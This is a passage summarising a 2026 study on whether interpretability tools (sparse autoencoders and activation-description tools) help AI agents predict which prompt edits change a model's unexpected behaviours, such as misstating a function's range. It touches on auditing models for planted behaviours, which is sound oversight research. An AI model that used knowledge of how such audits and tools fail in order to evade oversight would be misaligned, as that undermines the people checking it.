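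Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, collected unexpected behaviours that models already had instead of planting them. In one case, a model misstated the range of a function whose parameters had the misleading names "max" and "min". An AI agent proposed causes, edited the prompt to test each one, and compared how often the behaviour occurred across 30 replies. They counted a claimed cause as true if the edit changed that frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed it by 15 or less. The misleading names counted as a true cause because renaming the parameters "a" and "b" changed the frequency by at least 50 points.

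Other agents then predicted whether an edit would change the behaviour. Some saw only the conversation, and others could also use a sparse autoencoder or one of two newer tools that describe internal activity in words. All three tools had helped in earlier games with planted behaviours. Here, none made the predictions more accurate than reading the conversation alone, even when the predictor was Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model than the investigator in AuditBench.

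The tools usually described both the suspected cause and the behaviour, which were already visible in the conversation, but almost never indicated that one had caused the other. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the behaviours they studied were mostly simple and that anyone able to run the model could test the edits directly, whereas companies often use these tools where no such test is available. The researchers still regard causal claims based on the tools as only suggestive. Checking such a claim means changing the prompt or the model's internal activity, and it is often difficult to change only the suspected cause.
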